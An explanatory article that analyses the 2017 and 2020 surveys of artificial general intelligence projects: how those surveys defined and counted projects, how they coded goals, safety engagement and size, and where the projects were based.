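# Counting and locating the organisations that pursue artificial general intelligence

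## What is counted, and why researchers count it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can reason across a wide range of domains. Most AI is narrow, designed for one kind of task and able to do little else. Dozens of groups, from laboratories inside large technology companies to software projects with a handful of contributors, say they want to build AGI, or do research towards it. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to list them all for people concerned with ethics, risk and policy, and it found 45 projects. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research organisation, later repeated the exercise with two colleagues, using a wider search. Their *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy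 and Baum, 2020) found 72.

Both numbers depend on what the researchers took AGI to be and on what they took as one item in the list.

### AGI and the terms close to it

The standard example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Fitzgerald and colleagues note that it might also beat him at multiplication, but at little else. For a fuller definition of AGI, they cite *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), a review of the field by Ben Goertzel, who leads two of the projects on their list. He defines a generally intelligent system as one that can pursue a variety of goals and carry out a variety of tasks in different settings. Because this definition is based on breadth, an AI could in principle be general without being very good at anything, although Fitzgerald and colleagues add that generality takes some sophistication and that people usually presume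 an AGI to be highly capable. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) instead emphasises learning, and defines general intelligence as the set of skills that lets a system acquire whatever specific knowledge it needs.

Human-level AI has intelligence comparable to that of humans, but it need not work the way a human mind does. For example, a chess program searches enormous numbers of positions where a human player relies on intuition, and it still plays as well or better. Superintelligence is AI that significantly exceeds human intelligence. Many writers expect it to come from a "seed" AI that repeatedly improves itself, though the seed would not strictly have to be an AGI.

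A cognitive architecture is the overall structure of an intelligent entity. Researchers mostly use the term for computer models of how people or animals think. Some of these are narrow models of a single process, such as attention or emotion. Others aim to model the whole of cognition, and this work overlaps with AGI research. Soar and ACT-R, two long-running American university projects, are examples of this overlap.

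Brain emulation means running a biological brain as a computation. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* says this would require recordings of brain activity, a reconstruction of the brain's wiring and a digital model built from both. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that this is likely a few decades away for a human brain. Some authors, including Baum in earlier work, have classed emulation separately from AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues treat it as a type of AGI, since an emulated brain would be a computational entity with general intelligence. This affects the count, because a researcher who classed brain modelling separately would probably have dropped two of the four largest projects in the 2020 list, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, both led from Lausanne.

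Fitzgerald and colleagues organised their list around the word AGI because developers use it. Human-level AI and superintelligence might change the world more, but few research groups describe their work in those terms. Fitzgerald and colleagues did not exclude any group explicitly trying to build either one, and they included some projects whose developers never call them AGI.

Researchers in the field do not agree on what AGI means. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a collection of papers on AGI, wrote that its precise definition is part of what the field studies. The roadmap paper *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* abbreviates the phrase in its title to "AGI", which removes the distinction between general and human-level. The computer scientist Pei Wang sets out several competing readings of "general" in his online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence*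 (2007, last updated February 2026). One is the ability to solve every problem that humans can solve, and people who hold this reading tend to see large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) as the right path. Another is the ability to solve every computable problem. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, fits that reading, although no computer could run it. A third requires only that the system can try any problem it is able to represent, which is roughly the claim for Wang's own system, NARS. The 2020 survey counts both AIXI and NARS as projects, but someone who held strictly to the first reading might list neither.

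Researchers disagree about whether Cyc counts as an AGI project. Cyc, begun in 1984, is a very large store of commonsense knowledge written in a formal language. In *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba, Avella Gonzalez and Tsotsos (2016) say that the Cyc project makes no claims about general intelligence, and cite its inclusion in a survey of AGI architectures as an example of unclear selection criteria. Fitzgerald and colleagues list Cyc as an AGI project, as does Wang, who quotes a passage from the project's website about the knowledge that a "general AI system" would need.

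Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was harder to classify. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning and related techniques, unless the group explicitly said it was trying to build AGI. They reasoned that there were far too many deep learning projects to survey one at a time, and that including them would have dominated the results and shown only that many people do deep learning. They also noted disagreement over whether deep learning could lead to AGI at all. The rule was sensible in 2020, but it made inclusion depend partly on what a group chose to say about itself. If two laboratories had the same methods and the same staff, one could be counted and the other left out. This has since become more awkward because, as Wang observes, many people now take "AGI" and "large language model" to mean the same thing.

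### Projects, companies, models and people

Baum and his colleagues count projects, which they define as groups that identify their work as AGI, or that do research and development towards something considered to be AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. One could instead count companies, the models they train, or the people who do the work.

The count for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, depends on whether researchers count projects, legal entities, models or people. The 2020 survey lists it as one project. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe it as having both a nonprofit and a for-profit part, so a count of legal entities would give at least two. It has trained many models, including at least four in the numbered series that reached GPT-4 in 2023. The 2020 survey also places OpenAI among its four largest projects, in a size class that begins at about 50 full-time staff.

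In other cases, projects do not match institutions or people one to one. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has two projects in the 2020 list, the China Brain Project and the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence. Soar is one project that spans the University of Michigan and a spin-off company. Goertzel heads both OpenCog, an open-source project, and SingularityNET, an online AI platform. Microsoft Research AI counts as one project, though it is a research group within a much larger firm. Wang goes furthest in merging entries. In his list of representative AGI projects, ChatGPT stands for every large language model by every developer, because he considers them similar enough at his level of description.

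The best unit to count depends on the purpose. A regulator needs to count companies or other legal persons, because those are what it can license or fine. Counting models is more useful for learning how fast the technology is moving, and only counting people reveals links between organisations. Projects suit questions about intentions, because a project is roughly the smallest group with a goal of its own, but its boundaries are a matter of judgement, unlike those of a registered company.

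### The questions behind the first survey

Much had been written before 2017 on whether AGI might cause a catastrophe and what governments should do about it. When Baum announced his survey, he complained that this work was "largely disconnected from the actual state of affairs in AGI R&D". Authors proposed treaties, review boards and surveillance schemes without knowing how many developers these would have to cover or where the developers were. In the 2020 report, which reuses much of the 2017 text, Fitzgerald and colleagues link each thing they recorded to a proposal or worry in that earlier literature.

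Researchers wanted to know how many AGI projects exist because, in one model of competition between developers, risk rises with the number of projects, and because the size of a group affects how well its members cooperate. Research on collective action suggests that small groups are better at some tasks, such as keeping a secret, and large groups at others, such as raising money for a fixed purpose.

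Location matters to anyone drafting law, because whether national law would be enough depends a good deal on how many of the projects are in one country. One author had argued for an international treaty, so that dangerous work could not simply move to a country without rules, and another had worked out how the United States might regulate AGI on its own.

The policy options for an AGI project depend on the kind of institution running it. Universities already have boards that review research on human subjects, and Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox had proposed similar boards for dangerous AGI research. Such boards would have little effect on a private company. Goertzel feared that large corporations would use AGI to concentrate wealth and bend government policy in their favour, so he argued for open-source development. Nick Bostrom argued against it because giving everyone the same code would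 make the race to finish first closer. Baum therefore recorded whether each project published its code. He also recorded whether it had any connection with a military, because Carl Shulman had warned that states might pursue AGI for economic and military dominance.

The goals proposed in the literature ranged from building AGI that works out what humanity wants to building AGI that creates beings morally superior to humans. If projects have very different goals, each has more reason to care that its own AGI comes first. Scientists have also long been divided between pursuing knowledge for its own sake and working for the good of society, and Baum and his colleagues suspected that a group motivated by knowledge would pay less attention to danger. They checked separately for safety work. Some experts thought that small mistakes in an AGI's goals could be catastrophic, others thought ordinary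 care would be enough, and a few dismissed the danger altogether, so it was useful to know what the developers themselves believed and did.

Fitzgerald and colleagues used each project's size as a rough proxy for its capacity to build AGI, and warned that size could mislead. They would have preferred to measure capacity itself, but could not. That capacity depends on talent, money, computing power and management, and on whether the project's technical approach can work at all. Developers often do not publish information about the first few of these, and experts disagree about which approaches can work.

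### Earlier technical reviews

Lists of AGI designs existed well before Baum's, but they addressed engineering questions. *A world survey of artificial brain projects, Part I* (de Garis, Chen and colleagues, 2010) covers large-scale brain simulations. Its companion, *Part II* (2010), compares leading brain-inspired architectures, sorts them into four categories and discusses selected examples in more depth, focusing on how the parts of each design correspond to brain processes. In the same year, Samsonovich reviewed an online table of cognitive architectures that their developers had filled in. This method provides expert detail for every entry, but it misses any developer who does not take part.

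Kotseruba and colleagues came closest to a census. They complained that most reviews covered the same dozen famous cognitive architectures, and they wanted to include more. They collected 195 names from 17 surveys, catalogues and search results, and guessed that about 300 architectures existed, though there was no exhaustive list. They then cut the 195 to 86, of which 55 were still active. To stay in, an architecture generally needed a working implementation, several peer-reviewed papers, applications beyond a simple demonstration, and mechanisms for perception, memory, attention and learning. They relaxed some of these conditions for newer work. They left out large-scale brain models. They also left out deep learning, including the work of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, because they thought it did not yet amount to a unified model of intelligence.

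These rules work well for comparing designs, but they exclude much of what matters for policy, such as a young company that has published nothing or a large laboratory whose method does not fit the category. Wang's list is similarly selective. He includes a project only if it is clearly oriented to AGI, still very active and well documented in technical publications, and he says that many recent projects fail the last test. Baum and his colleagues instead used the technical reviews to find names. The 2020 search drew on eleven of these reviews.

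### Coding, and what a lower bound means

After finding a project, Fitzgerald and colleagues coded what they read about it. In social science, coding means assigning text, such as a website or an interview, to fixed categories by stated rules, so that descriptions can be turned into counts like "one academic project and three government projects". The researchers started with categories suggested by the literature and revised them as they read.

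Some codes are indisputable, such as the University of Southern California being an academic institution in the United States, but others depend heavily on the coding rule. For a project's goals, the researchers counted only explicit statements by the project and its team, so a company that never mentions profit does not receive the code "profit", even if it is clearly a business. The resulting figure measures companies' stated motives. Whether a group belongs in the list is also a coding decision, and Fitzgerald and colleagues accept Goertzel's description of the AGI community as a "fuzzy set". They recoded a few of the 2017 entries on reflection and published their reasons for each project so that readers could disagree.

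The researchers call their total a lower bound because they used only public information and searched mainly in English, so they could easily have missed a project that is secret or publishes only in another language. The 2020 search found 24 projects that were active in 2017 but missing from the first survey. No search in 2017 could have found some of these. For example, a group founded in 2016 might not have put up a website until 2018.

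The total is a lower bound only on the projects that meet the researchers' own definition within a three-year window. Missing hidden projects can make the count too small, but a generous definition can make it too large. Anyone who agrees with Kotseruba and colleagues about Cyc, for example, would exclude it. The researchers also define "active" generously, counting a project for 2020 if it was active at any point from 2018 to 2020, even if it publicly disbanded in 2019. The total could therefore exceed the number of projects at work on any particular day.

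Other public records can fill some of these gaps, and the unit counted differs from one to the next. Researchers can trace the later history of the named projects to see which survived. With databases of AI models that estimate the computation used to train each one, they can count the developers of large systems, whether or not those developers mention AGI. Official registers and the signatories of public commitments provide lists of companies. Chinese research publications can reveal groups that an English search would miss. Researchers can also use staff pages, the author lists of papers and records of job moves to count people and see which organisations share them.

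## The project-by-project surveys of 2017 and 2020

For both surveys, the researchers gathered the names of possible AGI projects, decided which to count, and then coded each of those on seven attributes. Baum did this alone in 2017. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which he directs, described the 99-page result as "several months of careful work". For the second survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues had four research assistants and collected most of their data between June and September 2020.

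### Searching for projects

Baum started with the places where AGI researchers publish. He went through 11 technical surveys, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of proceedings from the AGI conferences and two online lists of projects. He also ran keyword searches in Google and Google Scholar, added projects he already knew, and followed up whatever these sources mentioned. A university group that presents at the AGI conference every year would be hard to miss in such a search, but a start-up with a website and no papers would come up only if the right keywords led to it.

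For 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues started with the 2017 list, read the journal issues and conference proceedings published since, and repeated the keyword searches. They also searched LinkedIn, the company database Crunchbase, and GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They used LinkedIn to estimate the staff of projects that did not name their people. They followed up suggestions from three readers of the 2017 survey, including Marek Rosa, who runs GoodAI, a Prague company on the list. Because the 2020 survey had no readers yet, they sent a draft to selected colleagues and asked them to suggest more projects.

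A project counted as active if it had put out a visible update between 2015 and 2017 for the 2017 figures, or between 2018 and 2020 for the 2020 figures. A paper, a blog post or a change to the website was enough. The researchers dated website changes using the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages. The update did not have to show technical progress, because a group might be doing its research in private. The rule would still drop a group that worked for three years without publishing anything or changing its website, and would keep one that did no research but continued to blog.

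### Deciding which candidates to count

Fitzgerald and colleagues put every candidate into one of five categories:

- Active AGI projects, which were working towards building AGI at some point from 2018 to 2020. There are 72 of these. (The introduction to the appendix that describes them gives the number as 70, but the numbered list in the main text has 72 entries.)
- Inactive AGI projects, which had been working towards AGI between 2015 and 2017 but had stopped by 2018, and for which the researchers had something new to record.
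- Other notable projects, 69 in all. This is a mixed group of inactive projects, projects that do related work without trying to build AGI, and narrow AI groups at large companies.
- Other projects, 39 in all, which claim a focus on AGI but show little or no AGI work.
- Candidates that the researchers did not think worth including.

The researchers tried to be complete only for AGI projects. They say their list of 69 notable projects probably omits some, so 69 is not a full count of any category. The list includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on safety, and Tsinghua University's Tianjic chip, hardware that an AGI developer might use.

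The rule excluding deep-learning groups unless they said they were building AGI probably shaped the list more than any other. Google therefore appears through DeepMind, while Google Brain, another of its AI groups, is listed only as a notable project. Google Brain had done some AGI work with DeepMind, but the researchers judged that it focused on narrow AI. Facebook appears through a single project, CommAI. The researchers also searched carefully for AGI projects at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter and found none, which they considered noteworthy given how much money these companies had.

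The researchers conceded that if deep learning could lead to AGI, the field would look substantially different from how they had described it, with major consequences for policy. They also noticed that projects had been moving towards deep learning and neural networks over the previous three years. The survey was therefore weakest in a part of the field that was growing quickly. They did not estimate how many groups the rule left out, so a reader who disagrees with it cannot simply correct the total.

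### The coding rules

Many of the published figures depend on how the researchers handled doubtful cases. For each attribute, the table lists the categories and the rule that mattered most.

| Attribute | Categories | Main rule for doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | Academic, government, nonprofit, private corporation, public corporation, none | A partner institution counts only if the project formally recognises it |
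| Source code | Open, available on request, not available | Any AGI-related code online makes the project open |
| Military connection | Yes, no, unspecified | Any link counts, including military money for basic research; "no" requires a statement from the project |
| Country | One lead country, any number of partner countries | The lead country is where the leadership sits |
| Stated goals | Humanitarian, intellectualist, profit, transhumanist, ecocentric, animal welfare, unspecified | Only explicit statements by the project or its team count; a project can have several goals |
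| Engagement on safety | Active, moderate, dismissive, unspecified | If a project fits more than one category, the most engaged one applies |
| Size | Small, small-medium, medium, medium-large, large | Only the AGI part of a project's work counts |

The size classes range from about five or fewer full-time staff to about 50 or more. The researchers used these numbers only as a guide and also considered part-time staff, outside collaborators, publications, funding and technical achievements, so a project with 12 employees is not necessarily in the class for five to 15.

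### Why there are two totals for 2017

In 2017, Baum reported 45 projects in 30 countries. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues reported 72 in 37 countries. Most of this 60% increase in the number of projects reported comes from better searching.

Of the 72 projects, 33 were on the 2017 list and 39 were not. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that 24 of those 39 had already been active in 2017. They also found BasicAI, a small project that had been active in 2017 and had since stopped. Adding these 25 projects to the original 45 gives 70 for 2017, in 36 countries.

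Of the 70 projects active in 2017, 57 were still active in 2020, including 33 from Baum's list and 24 he had not found. The other 13, BasicAI and 12 from his list, had ended. Another 15 projects had become active since 2017, bringing the total to 72. Using the same search methods and rules for both dates, the total rose by two in three years, rather than by the 27 obtained by comparing the 2020 total with the 45 projects on Baum's list.

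The sources of the new names support this. Of the 39, Crunchbase supplied 14, GitHub 11 and readers one, so 26 came from methods that Baum had not used. The old methods alone would have added 13 names to the 33 survivors, making 46, compared with 45 in 2017. Yamakawa (2021), in *The whole brain architecture approach*, also read the survey as showing little change in the overall number since 2017, though 15 new projects, mostly private, had joined. He works at the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Tokyo nonprofit that is one of the 72.

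The recount is less exact than it looks, because nobody in 2020 could search Crunchbase or GitHub as they had stood in 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues still consider the total of 70 at least approximately right, since profiles on both sites tend to stay online after a project stops. Their own figures cast some doubt on this. Of the 45 projects on the original list, 33 (73%) survived to 2020, compared with 24 of the 25 found in hindsight (96%). The likelier explanation for the gap is that dead projects are harder to find, though perhaps start-ups and hobby projects do last longer than the university groups that were common on the first list. If the overlooked projects had ended at the same rate as the listed ones, there would have been about 33 of them in 2017 instead of 25, bringing that year's total to about 78.

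A second bias works the other way. Six of the 24 projects had no public presence in 2017. The researchers could add these to the 2017 figure in hindsight, but they could not add projects that were still hidden in 2020 to the 2020 figure. Without the six, the number of public projects rose by eight, from 64 in 2017 to 72 in 2020. The two biases roughly cancel out, so the number of projects that fit this definition probably changed little over the three years.

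Some of the 2017 paper's other figures also changed, because Fitzgerald and colleagues recoded the original 45 projects under the 2020 rules. Baum named DeepMind, the Human Brain Project and OpenAI as the three largest projects. The recoding adds Blue Brain to the top size class for 2017, making four. Baum also counted six projects based in China, while the 2020 survey gives five for 2017. Of the 46 codes that differ between the two surveys, 22 changed because the projects had changed, 18 because the coding rules had changed, and six because of errors or oversights. Ten of the 18 rule changes concern size, which Baum had judged informally, without fixed ranges. One of the oversights was a 2017 paper Baum had missed, which should have given Leabra, a project at the University of Colorado, a "moderate" code for safety.

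### Size

The next table compares Baum's 45 projects after recoding, the 70 projects in the recount for 2017, and the 72 in the list for 2020. The goal counts add up to more than the number of projects because some projects stated more than one goal.

| | Original 2017 list, recoded | 2017 recount | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All projects** | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Small | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Small-medium | 12 | 21 | 23 |
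| Medium | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| Medium-large | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Large | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Safety:** active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Unspecified | 26 | 39 | 38 |
| **Goals:** humanitarian | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectualist | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Transhumanist | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Profit | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Ecocentric | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Animal welfare | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Unspecified | 10 | 17 | 18 |

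Almost three-quarters of the 2020 projects are in the two smallest size classes. Projects in the smallest class appear to be one person's hobby or side project, taking up less than one full-time job. Those in the largest class have more than 100 full-time staff and a great deal of money and computing power. Four projects are large (Blue Brain, DeepMind, the Human Brain Project and OpenAI), and two are medium-large (Microsoft Research AI and Vicarious, a San Francisco company). The total of 72 projects is a poor guide to how much work was going on because it counts DeepMind and a hobbyist's project equally.

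Of the 39 projects that Baum had not found, 25 are small, 12 are small-medium, and only Graphen and Sanctuary AI are medium. Sanctuary AI became active after 2017, so Baum's search seems to have missed only one project of medium size or larger. Fitzgerald and colleagues therefore warn that the new trends in their survey may concern only a small part of all AGI work.

The turnover was also mostly among small projects. The figures imply that nine of the 13 projects that ended were small, as were 11 of the 15 that began. The six biggest projects were the same in both years. This makes the surveys more useful to readers who care mainly about the large developers, if they accept the deep-learning rule.

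A project's size also doesn't establish how close it is to AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues allow that a small, underfunded group might get there first by luck.

### Stated goals, and the missing profit motive

More than half of the 2020 projects said they wanted to benefit humanity, for example by ending poverty or disease. The researchers call this a humanitarian goal. Projects with an intellectualist goal seek either the achievement of building AGI or the knowledge that people could gain by using it. Those with a transhumanist goal aim to benefit advanced biological or mechanical beings, possibly including the AGI itself. Three projects had an animal welfare goal, including the Human Brain Project, whose simulated brains could replace some animal testing.

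On Baum's original list, intellectualist goals were more common than humanitarian ones, 23 to 19. In 2020, humanitarian goals led 38 to 26. Most of this change also came from the wider search, because humanitarian goals already led 33 to 28 in the recount for 2017. The extra projects were mostly private companies, which often speak of benefiting humanity. Of the 45 corporate projects, 26 stated a humanitarian goal, while 12 of the 15 academic projects stated an intellectualist one.

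Only three projects stated profit as a goal, although 45 were at least partly in for-profit corporations. The coding rule explains much of this gap. The website of AGi3, a company founded by Peter Voss, gives its long-term goal as "developing and commercializing" AGI, so the researchers coded profit. Vincent Boucher, who leads a project named the Apollo Program for AGI, also describes his company as "developing and commercializing" its technology, but his project has no profit code, apparently because he does not call this a goal. DeepBrainz, Graphen and Intelligent Artifacts likewise market AGI as a product without stating profit as a goal. The researchers also did not count statements by parent companies, which matters for laboratories inside large corporations. Companies also have an obvious reason to emphasise goals such as curing disease over profit in their public statements.

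Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that the real number of profit-seeking projects may be higher. They did not code every company as profit-seeking, because a company might sell AGI to pay for something else. Also, three projects, GoodAI, Vicarious and the Ukrainian WILLIAM, explicitly reject profit as a goal.

The humanitarian codes can be just as literal. AIXI was coded humanitarian because its creator, Marcus Hutter, wrote in a book that human-level AI would be worth pursuing "to reap the benefits". DeepMind lists climate change as an important application, which could be a humanitarian or an ecocentric goal. The researchers chose humanitarian because the company mentioned climate change while discussing the great challenges facing humanity. They also note that one humanitarian project might want prosperity and another freedom, so projects that appear to agree could really disagree.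 They advise readers to treat the results for goals more loosely than those for any other attribute.

### Engagement on safety

The researchers coded a project as active on safety if it had dedicated efforts to make AGI safe, moderate if it acknowledged the issue but had no such efforts, and dismissive if it argued that the concern was mistaken. In 2020, 18 projects were active, 12 moderate and four dismissive. The researchers could not find enough information to classify the other 38. The share that was active or moderate rose only slightly, from 39% in the recount for 2017 to 42% in 2020.

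Fitzgerald and colleagues think these results strongly suggest widespread neglect of safety, although they add that some projects may attend to it without saying so publicly. Their conclusion is more convincing for larger projects than for small ones, because never mentioning safety is informative when a well-funded laboratory publishes a lot, but weak evidence when a hobbyist's only public document is a page of code.

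Some of the other codes rest on little evidence too. AGi3 is coded moderate because Voss spoke of "risks and dangers" in a 2015 interview. AERA, a project at Reykjavik University, is coded active because its researchers had written about keeping an AGI safe while it improves itself. They had argued that certain design principles would make this easy, so an active code does not mean a project is worried. The company AIBrain is coded unspecified because its chief scientist, Steve Omohundro, had worked on AI safety, but not for AIBrain.

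Baum wrote in 2017 that academic projects were "especially absent on safety", and Fitzgerald and colleagues still described them as relatively inattentive to it in 2020. The 2020 figures support this only weakly. Of the purely corporate projects, 19 of 42 (45%) were active or moderate on safety, compared with five of 13 purely academic ones (38%). One more active or moderate academic project would have closed the gap. The gap was larger between projects with purely humanitarian goals, of which 11 of 20 (55%) were active or moderate, and those with purely intellectualist goals, of which four of 11 (36%) were. With so few projects, even this larger gap could easily be due to chance.

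### Hidden, doubtful and overlooked projects

The six projects that existed unseen in 2017 are Cognitive Science & Solutions, Core AI, DeepBrainz, Mind Simulation, Mindtrace and Olbrain. Their websites went online after 2017, but the sites or other information indicate an earlier start. Some may have deliberately kept quiet while they developed their product, and others may have been slow to put up a website. Fitzgerald and colleagues infer that perhaps another six projects were active but unseen in 2020, which is one reason they call 72 a lower bound. Their estimate covers only projects that come into view within about three years, so it misses any that stay secret for much longer. They say that secret military programmes are beyond the scope of their work.

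The 39 "other projects" are another possible source of error in the count. (They are not the 39 projects new to the 2020 list; the matching numbers are a coincidence.) Most are small companies whose Crunchbase or GitHub profiles use words such as "AGI" and "superintelligence". The researchers found little or no AGI work at these projects, so they listed them separately and left them out of the total. They accept that some may be doing real AGI research out of public view, and suspect that others use the term to attract attention, for instance in search results. Including all of them would raise the total from 72 to 111.

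Leaving them out was sensible, but it does not quite fit the written definition, under which a group qualifies if it either identifies as an AGI project or does the relevant research. In practice, a small company that called itself an AGI project also had to show some AGI work, while the test for a deep-learning laboratory was whether it said it was trying to build AGI. Applying a single standard to both would raise or lower the total, depending on the standard.

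The researchers do not estimate how many projects they missed by searching in English. Their search did reach some groups in other countries, finding He4o, a Chinese project on GitHub, and three projects based in Russia.

Coding is also a matter of judgement, so Fitzgerald and colleagues publish their reasons for each code. This makes individual entries easy to challenge, but it does not measure how reliable the coding is overall. They do not describe any test in which two people coded the same projects independently. They corrected six errors and oversights from 2017, or about 2% of the codes for 45 projects and seven attributes. This gives a rough idea of the error rate, but it includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed. They recommend interviewing the people involved to learn about projects' real goals and unpublished safety work.

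There seems to have been no third survey of the same design, and later writers still use the 2020 total. The Millennium Project, a futures research organisation, quoted it in a submission to the United Nations, in a passage about a race to build AGI. It cited 72 projects in 37 countries without mentioning that 72 is a lower bound.

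## Where the surveyed projects were based and who hosted them

The Millennium Project's figure of 37 countries includes every country with a formal part in at least one of the 72 projects. Only 23 of them led a project. Fitzgerald and colleagues coded a country as leading a project if the project's leadership was based there. The other 14 were only partner countries, where a project had a second office or a formally recognised partner institution. Most projects had no partner country, but the Human Brain Project had 18.

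### Lead countries

| Country | Projects led, 2020 | Projects joined as a partner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 32 | 9 |
| China | 5 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 4 |
| Australia | 3 | 3 |
| Canada | 3 | 3 |
| Russia | 3 | 2 |
| Switzerland | 3 | 1 |
| India | 2 | 2 |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Czech Republic, Finland, France, Iceland, Iran, Ireland, Japan, Netherlands, Pakistan, Sweden, Turkey, Ukraine | 1 each | 0 to 3 each |
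| Germany, Israel | 0 | 3 each |
| 12 other countries | 0 | 1 or 2 each |
| No stated location | 2 | |

The two projects without a location, MARAGI and NDEYSS, are open-source and give no address. Of the 32 American projects, 13 were in California, four in New York and three in Pennsylvania. Ten other states and Washington, D.C. had one each, and the remaining project, OpenCog, has no identifiable home state. Universities account for much of this spread, since the companies were mostly in a few technology centres such as the San Francisco Bay Area and Seattle.

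Baum found in 2017 that almost all projects, including all the larger ones, were in the United States or an allied country. He thought this could simplify policymaking, because a few friendly governments could cover most of the field. Fitzgerald and colleagues make a similar claim for 2020, though they say "most" projects. This is right on a fairly narrow definition of an ally, since the NATO members of 2020, together with Australia and Japan, led 49 of the 72 projects (68%). The claim about the larger projects is harder to defend, because two of the four largest, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were led from Switzerland, which is neutral and outside NATO.

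The lead-country rule also goes by where a project works rather than who owns it. DeepMind counts as British because its leadership was in London, although the researchers name Google as its lead institution. Under an ownership rule, the United States would gain one of the four largest projects and the United Kingdom would keep only three small or fairly small ones. The lead-country rule would suit a government that wanted to regulate DeepMind's research site, but a government interested in the parent company would need the ownership rule.

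The order of countries below the United States means little. Two more British projects would have put the United Kingdom ahead of China, and two more Russian ones would have brought Russia level with China. Because the search was in English, it was more likely to miss projects in some countries than in others. For China, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that earlier studies had used scientists' own public claims to identify those pursuing "general purpose AI".

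### How the partner rule changes the map

Twenty projects had at least one partner country, up from 18 in 2017. Nine of the 20 were in just two countries. The Human Brain Project, a consortium of about 140 institutions, was in 19 countries. Six countries (Denmark, Greece, Hungary, Portugal, Slovenia and Spain) are counted only because of it, so removing it would reduce the total from 37 countries to 31. Also removing Nigel, an assistant program from a fairly small company in Oregon, would eliminate Italy and Norway and leave 29.

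The website of ACT-R, the cognitive architecture from Carnegie Mellon University, lists 110 collaborating institutions in 19 countries. Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded no partners for it because they could not confirm that any of the partnerships was still active, and the list includes people who had since moved on. Blue Brain's recorded partner countries fell from four in 2017 to none in 2020 after a web page listing its partners disappeared, though the researchers acknowledge that the project may have kept those partners.

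Scientists often write papers with colleagues abroad, but the researchers generally ignored such links unless the paper was central to the project. They accept that another coder could reasonably have drawn the line elsewhere. Including looser collaborations would have added countries such as Mexico, Morocco, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. The researchers also did not try to trace people who contribute only to open-source code. Since 33 of the 72 projects had put at least some AGI code online for anyone to download, there could be many such contributors in countries missing from the map.

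For 2020 the researchers meant to rely more on formal information and less on where team members lived, but they did not always do so. They followed the rule for Big Mother, a British nonprofit with volunteers in six other countries, and listed no partner countries for it. But they listed the United States as a partner of the Swiss company NNAISENSE because one of its founders lived in Texas, and they also based several of SingularityNET's partner countries on where individual staff were. DeepBrainz, a small Indian company, has an American partner, Google Cloud.

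OpenAI's entry lists DeepMind as a partner institution but gives no partner country, although DeepMind's lead country is the United Kingdom. This is probably an oversight, because the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative in Tokyo and Cerenaut Research in Australia have a similar partnership, and a partner country is listed for each. Consistent coding would make OpenAI the 21st multinational project.

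Even a project's lead country can depend on little evidence. Baum had coded SingularityNET as Chinese. Fitzgerald and colleagues moved it to the Netherlands, citing the address in its website footer, and judged that the information available in 2017 had not been enough to assign it to any country. AIBrain began in Seoul in 1997 and opened in California 15 years later, but it counts as American, also based on a website footer.

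These doubts affect the total number of countries far more than the American lead, which no plausible recoding would remove. The claim that AGI research "spans 37 countries" depends mostly on the partner rule. The growth since Baum's list is also mainly a result of how projects were searched for. His projects, recoded, had 14 lead countries, while the recount for 2017 gives 20 and the 2020 list gives 23.

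Few projects had a presence outside North America, Europe and East Asia. One had a presence in Africa (OpenCog, with a partner in Ethiopia) and two had one in Latin America, both in Brazil. Fitzgerald and colleagues count three in the Middle East: AGI Brain in Iran, Omega in Turkey and the Human Brain Project, through its Turkish partner. They overlooked Israel, which their own entries list as a partner of CommAI, Soar and the Human Brain Project. Adding CommAI and Soar brings the regional total to five.

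### The United States and China

China led five projects and was a partner in four more. The United States took part in six of these nine, making it China's most frequent partner. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought this suggested that the relationship between the two countries was "more cooperative than competitive".

The six projects are weak evidence for that. Four of them are single companies with offices in both countries. Baidu Research had one in Sunnyvale, California, Tencent AI Lab had one in Seattle, and the American companies AIBrain and Graphen had offices in China. An office abroad shows that a company was able to work there, but not that Chinese and American organisations were helping each other. A company might even open one to compete with local companies for researchers.

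Goertzel led the other two, OpenCog and SingularityNET, so two of the six links involve the same person. Neither project was larger than medium. OpenCog's entry names no Chinese partner institution. SingularityNET is the best candidate for real cooperation between organisations, since its partners included the OpenCog Foundation and Hanson Robotics, a Hong Kong company.

The three Chinese projects with no American part were the China Brain Project, the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence and He4o, a programmer's project on GitHub. The first two belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, and both had military connections. In this small sample, the recorded links to the United States involved companies and Goertzel's projects, not the state projects.

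The largest American projects had no recorded Chinese part either. Microsoft Research had staff in China, but the researchers could not tell whether any of them worked on AGI, so they left China out of that entry. Counting shared countries also gives the United States more partnerships with China (six) than with the United Kingdom (four), which is another reason to doubt that this method measures cooperation.

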